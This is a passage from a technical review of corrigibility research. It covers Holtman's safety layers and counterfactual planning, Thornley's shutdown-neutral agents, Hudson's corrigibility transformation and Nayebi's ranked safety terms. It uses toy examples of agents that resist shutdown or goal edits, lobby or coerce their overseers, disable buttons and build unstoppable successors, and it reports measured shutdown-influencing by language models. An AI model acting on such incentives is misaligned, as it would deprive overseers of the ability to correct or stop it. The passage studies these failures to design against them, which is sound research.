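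Harms's definition of corrigibility has no accepted formal version. In 2024 he worked through small mathematical examples and acknowledged a large gap between his definition and a formal measure. Potham and Harms list such a measure as still to be designed. Their paper is a research plan without results, and it proposes tests on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters.

The designers could also get this goal wrong. Suppose they measure the owner's power by counting working off switches, and the robot has three. A technician arrives to install a better measure and remove a switch that nobody uses. By the old measure, removing the switch reduces the owner's power from 3 to 2, so the robot resists. Like Christiano, Potham and Harms hope that a nearly corrigible model will become more corrigible, but they present this as a hypothesis. In this example, it would hold only if the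 faulty measure already gave enough weight to the owner's ability to replace it.

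## Agents that protect their own utility function, 2019 to 2021

A coffee robot that knows its goal is stored in a file, and knows what editing that file would do, will protect the file. Koen Holtman has published two designs that treat this tendency in opposite ways. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman 2020, first released in 2019) makes the shutdown behaviour part of the goal, so the robot protects that too. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman 2021) has the robot plan with a model of the world in which its goal never changes.

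### A reward function inside the world

The 2019 paper's main example is an agent that runs a car factory and maximises its total reward. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while spending the rest of its resources on lobbying. A petrol car earns a reward of 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button after the sixth step. Without a safety layer, the agent lobbies them to delay pressing it, and with enough influence it stops them from ever doing so.

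Soares and colleagues had modelled an agent whose utility function nothing in the world could alter. Holtman calls such a function "Platonic" and argues that this partly explains why their agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour. He makes the reward function part of the world instead. A state *rx* consists of the reward function *r* now stored in the agent and everything else, *x*. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

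Σ p(rx, a, sy) · [r(rx, sy) + γ · V(r, sy)]

where *sy* is a possible next state and *s* is the reward function the agent will have then. V(r, sy) is the value, judged by *r*, of what the agent will do once it is maximising *s*. This is the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, so it knows that a coffee robot with an edited file will bring tea.

### The two parts of the layer

The safety layer changes the reward function as follows, where R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards:

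| Time | Reward |
|---|---|
| Before a press | R_N + g |
| At the step when the press comes | R_S + f |
| After that | R_S |

The first part, f, is a correcting term. From the present situation, it equals the value of continuing with the normal goal minus the value of pursuing the shutdown goal. In the factory, an agent with this term doesn't lobby at any of the strengths Holtman tested.

The 2015 term was calculated from the agent's earlier action, whereas this one is calculated from the situation when the button is pressed. This removes most of the agent's reason to build the mechanical arm that presses the button after tails, because f no longer compensates the agent as if the coin had landed heads. In Holtman's simulation of a similar gamble, an agent with the 2015 term gambled even with a 30% chance of winning, while the new agent gambled only when the chance was at least 50%. At those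 odds, the new agent may still build the arm if it loses no utility by doing so, so the designers have to make sure that building the arm lowers its utility.

The other part, g, gives the agent a reason to keep shutdown workable. It subtracts 10,000 at any step before a press if an agent pursuing the shutdown goal from that situation would score below a threshold. In one simulation, the factory will lose its ability to make electric cars at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3. An agent with both parts gives up the car, but an agent with only f doesn't, because it plans as if it would go on making petrol cars.

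The same penalty would deal with construction machinery that keeps running after the button is pressed. With a threshold of −10, disobedient software is worth 100 − 10,000 = −9,900, and obedient software is worth 99.9. Taping over the button doesn't help the agent, since the penalty applies whether or not anybody can press it. By the removal test, this part of the layer depends on representing successors. If we delete the variable for how the machinery responds to a press, both designs seem safe to the agent, and it chooses the disobedient software to gain the extra 0.1.

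The penalty covers only harm that the shutdown reward measures. Holtman describes a machine that builds petrol engines but not whole cars. The shutdown reward counts whole cars, so g gives the agent no reason to make this machine stoppable.

### Guarding the instruction to stop

An agent's later versions are successors too, and for these the design relies on the agent's drive to protect its goals. Holtman compares two actions with the same effects, except that one also alters the shutdown reward stored in the agent. He proves that the agent avoids the alteration if there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed and the alteration would change what the agent does afterward.

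Suppose the coffee robot's normal trip is worth 10 and stopping after a press is worth 2 under R_S, so f = 10 − 2 = 8. A software update would delete only the robot's instruction to stop.

- If the robot refuses the update and somebody presses the button, it stops and gets 2 + 8 = 10.
- If it installs the update and somebody presses the button, it keeps rolling. Judged by its present reward function, that is worth 0 + 8 = 8.

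With a 30% chance of a press, the update loses 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, so the robot refuses it.

The 2015 correcting term would have cancelled this loss, because it subtracts whatever shutdown utility the agent will actually receive. The bonus for the updated robot would have been 10 − 0 = 10, so the robot would have been indifferent to the update. Holtman's term subtracts what a robot with an intact shutdown goal would have received, so it doesn't compensate the robot for damage to its goal. It still compensates for damage to the robot's surroundings, such as machinery that won't stop, which is why the layer also needs g.

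If we delete the link between the stored reward function and the robot's later choices, the robot expects to stop after a press with or without the update. Both options are then worth 10, so it may install software that removes its own shutdown behaviour. The proof therefore needs the same self-representation that made the robot barricade its door against the technician. Omohundro's drive to protect the utility function usually obstructs correction, but here it keeps the robot correctable.

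The drive also protects any mistakes in the layer. A follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), separates a permanent *container* reward function from a *payload* that people can replace through an input terminal. The container tells the agent to maximise the current payload and compensates it for each replacement. The agent guards the container but not the payload. The coffee robot's owner could switch it to tea by typing a new payload. But if the container had an error, the robot would barricade the door against a technician who came to fix it, since that edit doesn't go through the terminal.

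### Weasels, cats and self-sabotage

Holtman's proofs for the 2019 design assume three conditions:

- **C1:** Whether the agent has the full reward function, the normal one or the shutdown one, its best action in any situation leaves that function unchanged and stops anything else from changing it.
- **C2:** The rewards don't depend on which of these functions the agent has stored.
- **C3:** The rest of the world doesn't respond to which of them the agent has stored.

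C1 depends partly on the agent, which breaks ties in favour of leaving its reward function alone. It also depends on the universe, because no design would be corrigible if a weasel that nobody could stop chewed through the agent's wiring. Holtman also simulates a cat that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes f. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to postpone the button press.

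A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the required bribe to about 5,000 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty might devote a lot of resources to shielding itself from meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. Someone could get two cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

Holtman discovered why C3 matters when he couldn't complete his proof without it. Suppose that after a press the coffee robot's new task is to serve tea, which is worth 4, and the normal trip is worth 10. Then f = 10 − 4 = 6, and a press is worth 4 + 6 = 10. Now suppose the robot builds a device that reads its reward-function file and jams the tea cupboard if the file contains only the shutdown reward. To calculate f, the robot imagines itself with exactly that file. The imaginary robot finds the cupboard jammed and gets only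 1, so f rises to 10 − 1 = 9. The real robot's file still contains the whole layer, so its cupboard opens and a press is worth 4 + 9 = 13, which is more than the normal trip and gives the robot an incentive to get the button pressed.

Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*. It requires a good deal of self-representation, because the robot has to know that its reward function has a physical form that a device can read. His remedy is to change the imaginary robot so that it pursues the shutdown goal while its file still contains the whole layer, which means the device can't distinguish it from the real robot. This version needs only a condition like C1.

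### Six desiderata, with different kinds of support

Holtman claims that the agent meets all five formal desiderata of the 2015 paper and a sixth of his own, which is that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it needs to shut down successfully. The support varies:

| Desideratum | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Proof |
| 2 and 3. Don't prevent or cause a press | Physical design that makes pressing or disabling the button expensive |
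| 4. Build only obedient successors | Proof for the agent's own reward function; g and an informal argument for other machines |
| 5. Otherwise pursue the normal goal | Proof, with g counted as part of that goal |
| 6. Maintain what shutdown requires | g, if the surroundings aren't hostile |

In the simulations, a small difference in car production determines whether the agent meets desiderata 2 and 3. The agent leaves the button alone if disabling it lowers production by 1%, but disables or presses the button if disabling it raises production by 1%.

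Holtman's informal argument for desideratum 4 covers cases like the engine-building machine. He expects capable agents to prefer machines they can stop, because an agent may later want to give a machine a different task. This is plausible for machines the agent might need to redirect, but it is not a reason to build machines that the programmers can stop, and it fails if the agent is sure what it will want. His 2021 paper is more cautious and describes the general problem of stopping every possible subagent as unsolved.

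### Planning in an edited world

The 2021 design drops the correcting terms. The agent acts in what Holtman calls the *learning world* and uses its record of past observations to learn how that world responds to its actions. It then builds a *planning world*, a model that its designers have deliberately made inaccurate in some respect. It works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

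A stop button is the simplest case. In the planning world, the agent keeps working after people press the button, so the coffee robot gains nothing by taping over it. In the real world, a separate rule makes the robot stop when someone presses the button.

Holtman gives a general recipe for making an agent indifferent to some feature of the world:

1. Draw a diagram of the learning world, including the agent's record of its observations.
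2. Draw a planning world based on what the agent has learned, and mark its decisions and rewards.
3. Find every path of arrows that runs from a decision through the chosen feature to a reward. Break each one by deleting or rerouting arrows.
4. Define the agent as one that plans in the second diagram and acts in the first.

An agent is defined as indifferent to a feature if setting that feature to any value leaves the agent's expected utility the same. If a decision can affect a feature, but no path runs from a decision through that feature to a reward, the agent is always indifferent to it. Deleting all the rewards would also make the agent indifferent, but it would then have no reason to do anything useful.

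The main application is an agent with an input terminal through which people can replace its reward function. This setup can be drawn as a diagram with one column for each moment, containing the signal from the terminal, the rest of the world, the agent's action and a reward. Arrows run from the action to the next column's world, and from there to later signals, because the agent can tamper with the terminal or influence whoever uses it. In the unedited diagram, another arrow runs from each signal to the reward in the same column, because the signal determines what counts as a reward.

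An agent that plans with the unedited diagram is dangerous. In Holtman's example, the agent can either make 10 paperclips for a reward of 10 or spend the step typing in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000. It chooses to type, and it would fight people for control of the keyboard even with a 1% chance of winning.

The designers then move the start of every reward arrow to the signal in the first column. The agent's actions can still change later signals, but no arrow leads from those signals to a reward. If the agent typed in the huge function, it would now lose 10 paperclips and gain nothing, so it makes paperclips instead. When people replace the reward function, the agent replans from the new signal as though that signal were permanent.

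Holtman says this agent behaves exactly like the agent with the container and payload. It is easier to see why the terminal is safe in this later version, because the arrows in the diagram show it, whereas the earlier version needed a dense proof about a compensation term.

### Where the ignorance is

The edited agent plans much as an ignorant agent does, but it needn't be ignorant of itself. Holtman points out that its record contains samples of its own behaviour, because each entry includes what it saw and what it did. A second learning system could use these samples to predict the agent's policy, but his designs never use such predictions to build a planning world.

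The planning world may still contain some self-knowledge. The agent might see its own computer or read the design documents online, and include the hardware in its model of the room. Holtman requires the model to predict correctly what would happen after any action the agent might take, including actions its real computer would never choose. The agent's decision, not the modelled computer, must therefore move its arms and wheels in the planning world. The coffee robot could know all of its own circuitry and still not use that knowledge to predict that it will bring tea next week.

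The terminal design needs no self-representation under the removal test. Holtman notes that designers can leave the later signals out of the planning diagram without changing the agent's choices.

But an agent that doesn't plan around its own future has less reason to protect itself. If the planning world includes the agent's computer, the agent is mostly indifferent to what happens between the computer's inputs and outputs. It might wreck its own safety software while trying to get at the register that stores its paperclip count. The 2021 agent relies on its designers to guard its reward function, whereas the 2019 agent does this itself. Holtman suggests capping the reward and surrounding the computer with alarm sensors. If the penalty for triggering an alarm is 200 times the largest possible gain from tampering, a plan with a 99% chance of going undetected still has an expected penalty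 of twice that gain.

The agent also has no reason to pass its safety mechanisms on to the subagents it builds. It designs them to do well in the planning world, where stop buttons have no effect, so fitting one to the trolley would waste parts.

Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world from the real agent. Only the planning-world agent maximises the reward, and the stop button does not limit its reward there. The real agent just carries out the action that the planner has chosen. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the button limits its reward and remove it, because the objection confuses the two agents. His reply holds as long as the agent works as designed. He grants that a bad prediction or a random exploratory action could still damage the button.

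### Lobbying for other reasons

An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal is not necessarily indifferent to the people who use the terminal. Holtman reports that in one case from his 2020 work, an agent that provably satisfies all six desiderata still does some "lobbying for other reasons". His 2021 paper explains that the problem arises because, in a planning world where the terminal doesn't work, people who can't correct the agent may end up attacking it.

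The coffee robot shows how this might lead to lobbying. Suppose it predicts that its owner will decide on Wednesday that she wants tea. In reality, the robot would obey when she typed in the new goal. But in its planning world, it keeps bringing coffee after she types it, and she locks the robot in a cupboard, which reduces the value of the week from 10 to 4. Talking her out of tea on Tuesday would reduce the value only to 9, so the robot lobbies her if it can, even though the signal itself has no effect on its rewards. Designers might try to discourage fights by making the people in the planning world stronger, but Holtman warns that this could make the real agent more dangerous.

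The planning world also allows coercion. An agent might threaten people into helping it make paperclips, and its threats may work better if it first blocks access to the stop button. Holtman therefore claims only that the safety layer "partially, and sometimes fully" suppresses the incentive to manipulate people.

### The dispute over the proofs

The abstract of the 2019 paper describes a layer that can make "arbitrarily advanced" agents corrigible. Yudkowsky, who hadn't read the paper, doubted that it could fulfil such large claims. Turner read about six pages and raised more specific objections in an online exchange with Holtman. He argued that the proofs establish a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. He wanted corrigibility to be a way of reasoning in which an agent recognises that its goals may be flawed and therefore defers to people. He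 also objected to calling the simulated agent "superintelligent", since the simulator computes optimal policies in toy environments. Those policies needn't resemble the reasoning of a capable agent that has learned about a complicated world.

Holtman replied that he had used "corrigible" as shorthand for the six desiderata and wouldn't know how to begin formalising humility. He had deliberately defined a "superintelligent" agent as one perfectly adapted to maximising utility in its universe. The abstract limits the result to "non-hostile universes", and he claims to reduce the risk of failure, not eliminate it.

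Turner also asked how an agent with a learned world model could distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's agent stops whenever the button is pressed, whatever the cause, because he preferred occasional accidental stops to trusting a learned detector in an emergency. He advised against building an agent that might rebuild its whole way of reasoning and so lose track of what the button is.

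Holtman's best answer to the objection about toy settings is that his models are specifications rather than forecasts. He distinguishes a model used as a specification, which describes what engineers should build, from one used as a theory, which an observation can refute. An optimal policy in a car factory is poor evidence about how a future AI will think, but it can still reveal a fault in a specification, as the self-sabotage example did.

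This answers Turner only for agents whose designers write the planner themselves. Holtman says engineers could build his counterfactual planners by modifying existing learning systems that plan with an explicit world model. They could also reward an ordinary learner for copying the planner's actions, but he warns that the training might take impractically long. Even if the training succeeded, matching the planner's actions wouldn't show that the learner had adopted the planner's edited world, and the proofs wouldn't cover what the learner did outside training.

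## Incomplete preferences, transformed goals and separate safety terms, 2023 to 2026

Every earlier design specifies how an agent compares being shut down with continuing to run. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that don't compare the two. Rubi Hudson and Aran Nayebi keep the comparison. Hudson's design changes an agent's goal so that accepting an update always scores slightly higher than refusing it, and Nayebi's scores obedience separately from the task and gives obedience more weight.

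### No preference about how long to run

Thornley starts from a theorem about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it themselves. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the theorem's six assumptions. Under them, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward. One assumption is that the agent predicts what it will choose at the next step. The plain robot does much the same when it settles on a complete rule in advance, so the theorem seems to cover it too.

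The theorem doesn't cover an agent with neither preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown, and its length is how long the agent runs. A POST robot prefers ten coffees before an evening shutdown to nine, but it has no preference between ten before an evening shutdown and four before a noon shutdown.

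A POST robot's lack of preference is different from indifference. A robot that was indifferent between ten coffees by evening and four by noon would prefer eleven by evening to four by noon, so one extra coffee would give it a reason to stay on. A POST robot would still have no preference. Decision theorists call such preferences *incomplete*.

POST compares only definite trajectories, and most actions could lead to several. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions together imply *Neutrality+*, under which the agent chooses as if it couldn't affect how long it will run. Suppose the coffee robot can tape over its button in the morning, which takes as long as delivering one coffee:

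| | Leave the button | Tape the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of shutdown at noon | 50% | 10% |
| Coffees if it stops at noon | 4 | 3 |
| Coffees if it runs until evening | 10 | 9 |
| Ordinary expected value | 7 | **8.4** |

An ordinary robot tapes the button. A neutral robot ignores the first row and gives each length a fixed weight, so it values leaving the button alone one coffee more than taping it, whatever the weights are.

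This robot has to represent how long it will run. Without that variable, it can only compare 7 with 8.4, and it tapes the button. But it doesn't need variables for its utility function, beliefs or policy. Representing how long it will run isn't self-representation in the sense used here, because when its wheels lose power is a fact about a machine in the office, like when the heating goes off.

Suppose the robot can build a trolley that will deliver six coffees after somebody shuts the robot down at noon. If length means the time until the robot itself stops, the trolley raises the noon total from four to ten, and the neutral robot has a reason to build it. POST therefore doesn't meet formal desideratum 4. One answer is that people can watch for agents building new agents, and train against it, more easily than they can anticipate every way of resisting shutdown. A neutral robot also wouldn't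 use resources to hide the trolley just to avoid being shut down. But it might hide the trolley from people who would take it away, because hiding it would raise the total for every length.

### Training for neutrality

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to behave this way on small grids. The agent plays a series of games in which it collects coins, and it can make a game longer by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a game shrinks with each earlier game in the series in which the agent chose the same length. With a discount of 0.9, for example, the reward for the fourth long game in a row is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 times the reward for the first. The agent can't tell which game of the series it is playing, so it can't deliberately alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at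 random and collect as many coins as it can before shutdown. The reward depends on the agent's past choices, but the training program counts them, so the agent needs no record of them.

The experimenters measure two things:

- **Neutrality** = −Σ Pr(L = l) · log₂ Pr(L = l)
- **Usefulness** = Σ Pr(L = l) · E[C | L = l] / M(l)

L is the length of the game, C is the number of coins collected, and M(l) is the highest expected number of coins that any policy can collect in a game of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality is 1 for an agent that picks each length half the time and 0 for one that always picks the same length. The simple agents learned to be useful and neutral.

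Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learners and large language models. Their online summary, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports that the reinforcement learners were 11% or 18% more useful than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. The language models came close to the maximum. The experimenters then put two language models in an unfamiliar setting, where they could pay to influence when shutdown happened:

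| | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The first row matters more for a model that picks its actions at random, even though the second looks like near-complete success. At these probabilities, the trained Qwen model would still give something up to influence shutdown about three times in ten, while a fully neutral agent would never do so.

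*ShutdownMod* (2026), for which Thornley is one of the contacts, is a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's work, lets the agent check that the request is genuine, and records whether the agent stops. Like the earlier tests, it measures behaviour, so it can't show whether the agent represents how long it will run.

### A narrower problem and a safety tax

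Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem is shorter than the 2015 one. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. This covers formal desiderata 1, 2, 3 and 5 but omits the fourth, which concerns successors.

Thorstad narrows the problem further. He sets aside informal requirements 2, 3 and 4 (deception, repair and preserving control) as beyond his scope. He also replaces the button with any shutdown request, and allows an agent to encourage such requests. For his main argument, he requires obedience only where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. This suits his purpose of assessing whether the shutdown problem supports claims about existential risk. But a robot with a frayed cable and a disobedient trolley could satisfy these conditions as long as it stopped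 when asked. Without the repair and preservation requirements, the agent no longer has to predict how its successors will behave, which was the most demanding part of the 2015 list.

Thorstad also raises the main objection to POST, that it imposes a high *safety tax*, or loss of performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or step on the delay button and collect two in a long one. A neutral agent averages 1.5 coins and an agent that always steps on the button gets 2, yet both score the maximum of 1 for usefulness. If the long game offers 100 coins instead, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and the other gets 100.

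As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A more direct reply is that the extra coins in this example come from delaying shutdown, which the training is meant to stop agents from caring about. The objection is stronger where running for longer is harmless. For instance, if a flat battery counts as a shutdown, a neutral robot won't give up a single coffee to recharge.

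Hudson objects that an agent of this kind can give too much weight to very unlikely events. Suppose the robot can make coffee cup by cup, making 4 by noon and 6 by evening, or spend the morning setting up a large urn, making 0 by noon and 9 by evening. If it weights the noon and evening totals equally, the cups are worth 5 and the urn 4.5, so it makes cups. But if the real chance of a noon shutdown is 1%, the urn would average about 8.9 coffees and the cups about 6. The designers could give the evening total more weight, but they would need to know the odds of a noon shutdown when they trained the robot.

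### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* takes almost any goal and builds a version of it that accepts updates. To see how, suppose again that the coffee robot delivers one coffee a day from Monday to Friday, and a technician will come on Monday night to make it count teas instead. The construction has four steps:

1. **Make the agent short-sighted.** It now cares only about the reward for its next action. That reward is Q(s, a), the total that the original goal would be expected to yield if the agent did *a* in situation *s*. This changes nothing yet, because barricading the door is still worth 4 and letting the technician edit the file is worth 1.
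2. **Let it refuse updates for free.** Every action comes in a version a₀ that refuses updates and a version a₁ that accepts them. Carrying on and refusing is worth 5, so the robot no longer has any reason to barricade the door.
3. **Pay both versions as if the agent had refused.** The reward becomes Q(s, a₀) in either case, which leaves the robot indifferent between refusing and accepting.
4. **Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.**

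The finished reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1]

where the last term is δ if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. With δ = 0.1, the robot's options are worth:

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on, refuse the edit | **5** | 5 |
| Carry on, accept the edit | 1 | **5.1** |
| Barricade the door, refuse | 4 | 4 |
| Barricade the door, accept | 4 | 4.1 |

Theorem 1 states that the transformed goal is corrigible in Hudson's sense, which means that the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if updates could never change its goal. The agent also performs as well on the original goal as an agent with that goal would, until the first update signal arrives. The theorem assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival. The claim about performance also assumes that the world doesn't respond to which goal the agent has.

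This definition allows some behaviour that would count as a failure by the 2015 paper's standards. Like an indifferent robot, the transformed robot acts as if nobody will correct it, so it won't give up 0.1 of a coffee to mend a frayed cable. It would also dismantle the technician's keyboard if the parts were useful. Hudson notes that designers must ensure the robot would achieve less of its goal if it disrupted the update channel, because the goal doesn't strictly discourage disruption that loses the robot nothing.

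### Predictions in place of the correcting term

The reward resembles the correcting term, f, because both give the agent the value it would have expected without the correction. For the 2015 term, that value is calculated assuming the agent observes that nobody has pressed the button, and the agent with the mechanical arm could turn that observation into a sign that its coin had landed heads. For Hudson's reward, the value is calculated assuming the agent chooses to refuse the correction. An agent that refuses carries on whether or not the arm presses the button, so it gains nothing by building the arm.

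Hudson describes the old fault as an incentive for an agent to manipulate its own beliefs, although the arm worked without any false belief. The transformation also deals with that incentive, because the agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. An action that inflated the agent's forecasts would come too late to raise the reward. By Theorem 4, the same holds for an agent that tampers with its goal.

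The formula refers to the agent's own predictions, but the robot needs no variable for them. It cares only about the present reward, so it never has to forecast its future estimates. It also doesn't have to know what the technician's edit would do, because Q(s, a₀) assumes that the edit fails. If we delete the variable for the robot's utility-function file, all four figures for the transformed goal stay the same. The designers have to supply a working way to refuse, a definition of which signals count as proper updates, and enough training for the predictions to be useful. If the robot stops refusing, they may also have to make some updates fail at random, so that it still gets evidence about what happens when one fails.

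One objection is that designers would be giving a veto to an agent they don't trust. Hudson replies that the robot uses the same estimate for both versions of an action, so accepting still comes out ahead by δ even if the estimate is badly wrong. This holds only if training has given the agent this goal.

The first experiment tests what happens with and without the veto. It adapts the off-switch grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with one square that sends a proper shutdown signal and another that sends an improper one, each with a 90% chance. The agent can disable either square, and can also ignore the proper signal. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times:

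| Agent | Accepted proper shutdown | Disabled the proper signal |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% |
| Standard | 6% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 63% |

These figures are for grids where both squares started active. The transformed agents accepted almost every signal they received. The agents without a veto usually disabled the signal, which supports Hudson's case for including a veto.

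In the second experiment, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggers an update that makes it collect only ripe fruit. The transformed agents accepted the update about 95% to 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for standard agents. A large reward for being updated worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful (96%) but less well when it was scarce (74%). Agents that couldn't refuse mostly avoided supervised fruit.

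### Who decides which successors are safe?

The basic transformation doesn't cover newly created agents, but Theorem 3 covers them with two additions. First, an agent can refuse updates on behalf of every agent it creates, and every agent that those agents create, so it loses none of its goals by making a successor corrigible. Second, the designers list actions that create agents that are not *recursively corrigible*, and subtract a penalty for any action on the list. A recursively corrigible agent is corrigible itself and inclined to build only agents of the same kind.

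In the construction example, a penalty of 1 lowers the value of the disobedient software from 100 to 99, so the agent writes the obedient version, which is worth 99.9. Unlike the loss in the 2015 version, this penalty isn't cancelled by a correcting term.

The theorem takes the list as given. If the designers have labelled every program the robot could write, the robot can use those labels without knowing what the machinery will do after a press. If it has to label the programs itself, it needs the same model of its successors that the 2015 requirement called for. Hudson says that defining when an agent has created another one will take further research, and warns that an agent facing a large penalty has an incentive to exploit loopholes in the list.

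### Safety terms ranked above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses the *partially observable off-switch game*, in which the human and the robot each see only part of the situation. In this game, the robot may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

Suppose the coffee robot can see whether the milk is fresh or on the turn, and only the owner knows whether she is thirsty. All four combinations are equally likely:

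| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh milk | 10 | 3 |
| Milk on the turn | 1 | −10 |

If the robot always asks first, the owner has to answer without knowing whether the milk is fresh. Her best policy is to say yes only when she is thirsty, which gives an average of (10 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.75. If the robot serves coffee without asking when the milk is fresh and asks only when it is going sour, the average is (10 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3.5. A robot that shares her goal therefore serves coffee without asking her whenever the milk is fresh.

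Nayebi's agent asks anyway, because it maximises a weighted sum of five terms, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with the largest weight first:

- **U₁, deference:** +1 for asking first, −1 for acting without asking or for switching itself off
- **U₂, switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works
- **U₃, truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise
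- **U₄, low impact:** a penalty for changing how well the situation serves a range of other goals
- **U₅, the task:** a number between −B and B

The gaps between the weights must be large enough that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. For example, α₁ must exceed α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅. If asking has a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1, acting without asking loses 200 and can gain at most 20 from the task.

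Theorem 1 states that, in a single round, every optimal policy asks whenever it can, leaves the off switch working as well as before, tells the truth and has the least possible impact. Subject to that, it does its task as well as it can. This holds whatever the human and the robot can each see, and even if the human makes mistakes. The proof works because the first term directly rewards asking, so the agent defers for that reward rather than for anything it expects to learn. In the milk example, it gives up 0.75 per decision by deferring.

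### How strict the ranking is

Nayebi also argues that no single reward can satisfy all the 2015 desiderata in every setting. One could object that this rules out Nayebi's design too, since its five terms add up to a single number. In a 2026 workshop version, Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety terms work as strict priorities. This holds only while the task utility stays within its limit, B. If B is 10 but the robot finds a plan worth 1,000, a weight of 100 on asking won't stop it from going ahead without asking.

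*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. The robot compares how well its options respect the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. After an order to stop, stopping might score (1, 0) and covering the switch (0, 1,000,000), where the first number measures obedience and the second measures success at the task. The robot stops because 1 is greater than 0, however large the second number is. But if the first number is a probability, the robot would give up any amount of success at the task for a one-in-a-billion improvement in its chance of obeying, which brings back the problem of endless checking.

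Their paper also uses incomplete preferences, but these belong to the human. Suppose the owner can't say whether a biscuit with her coffee is better than a quieter robot. If the robot makes her choose, she may answer differently on different days, and the robot will conclude that she makes mistakes. In the off-switch game, a robot that thinks its owner makes mistakes has less reason to defer to her. The paper therefore calls for robots to allow for the answer "I can't compare these".

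### What Nayebi's agent must know

The deference term depends only on which move the robot makes. The switch-access term requires the robot to know about the switch, and the truthfulness term requires it to know what its words mean and whether they are true. The low-impact term is defined using the robot's beliefs. It compares what the robot would believe after acting with a baseline in which the robot does nothing, but the robot can calculate this without a variable for its beliefs, as with Hibbard's belief-based reward.

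The 2026 version does require self-representation, because one of the "other goals" in its low-impact term is that the robot's own five terms and weights stay unchanged. Suppose a software update includes a faster route to the kitchen but also deletes the deference term. A robot with a variable for its terms detects the penalty. Without that variable, the robot recommends the update to its owner and mentions only the faster route.

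This protection hinders correction less than a simple drive to guard one's goals would. The baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, so blocking an edit that a technician was about to make also counts as a change and reduces the robot's utility.

### From one round to many

Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, in which the robot can start new agents. Nayebi defines the action of starting an agent so that it copies the five terms into the new one. The trolley is obedient because the designers gave the robot no way to build any other kind of agent, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot would choose obedient successors.

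What the theorem does prove is a limit on the harm from errors. If the robot's terms or its planning are slightly wrong, the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where ε is the total error, C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one round later. An objection to the whole approach is that somebody still has to measure deference, truth and impact correctly. Nayebi's reply is that this bound turns the remaining problem into the ordinary one of training accurate estimates.

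The assumptions make that reply weaker than it sounds. Theorem 3 requires every safety margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. The margin for the low-impact term is at most α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the four safety weights, S is more than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means γ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one. Even with γ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is about 168,000 after five rounds, so the error would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

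Theorem 3 also guarantees that people will be better off on average than if they had shut the robot down at once. This guarantee requires the worst safe round to yield at least B on average, where B is the most that any round can yield. The 2025 version calls the design "implementable", while the 2026 version says it isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Checking a successor

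Copying the safety terms works until someone overwrites them. Nayebi therefore asks whether a general procedure could examine any modified agent and decide if it will ever violate corrigibility, and shows in Proposition 4 that no such procedure exists.

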